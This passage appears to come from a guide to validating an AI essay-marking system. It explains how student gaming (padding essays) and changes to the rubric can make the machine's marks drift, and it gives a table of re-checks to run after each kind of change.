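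Changes in students' behaviour are harder to notice. Suppose a machine relies on length, and longer essays in last year's class were better. If this year's students pad their work, length stops indicating quality, but checking the machine against last year's essays and marks again would not reveal the problem.

The standard can also change. A school may revise its curriculum or decide to give more credit for originality. A machine adjusted to last year's marks would continue to apply the old standard.

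| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model or its instructions | Run the new version on essays already marked, and work out a new adjustment if the marks have shifted |
| The question or type of writing | Mark a new random sample |
| The class or year group | Mark a new random sample, especially if the cut-points copied last year's distribution |
| Students know what the machine rewards | Mark a new random sample, and test the machine on padded or otherwise edited essays |
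| The rubric or the teacher's standard | Mark the old sample again before using it for any comparison |

To make these checks possible, the teacher should keep the sample essays, their human marks, the exact prompt, and the name of the model version that marked the essays.
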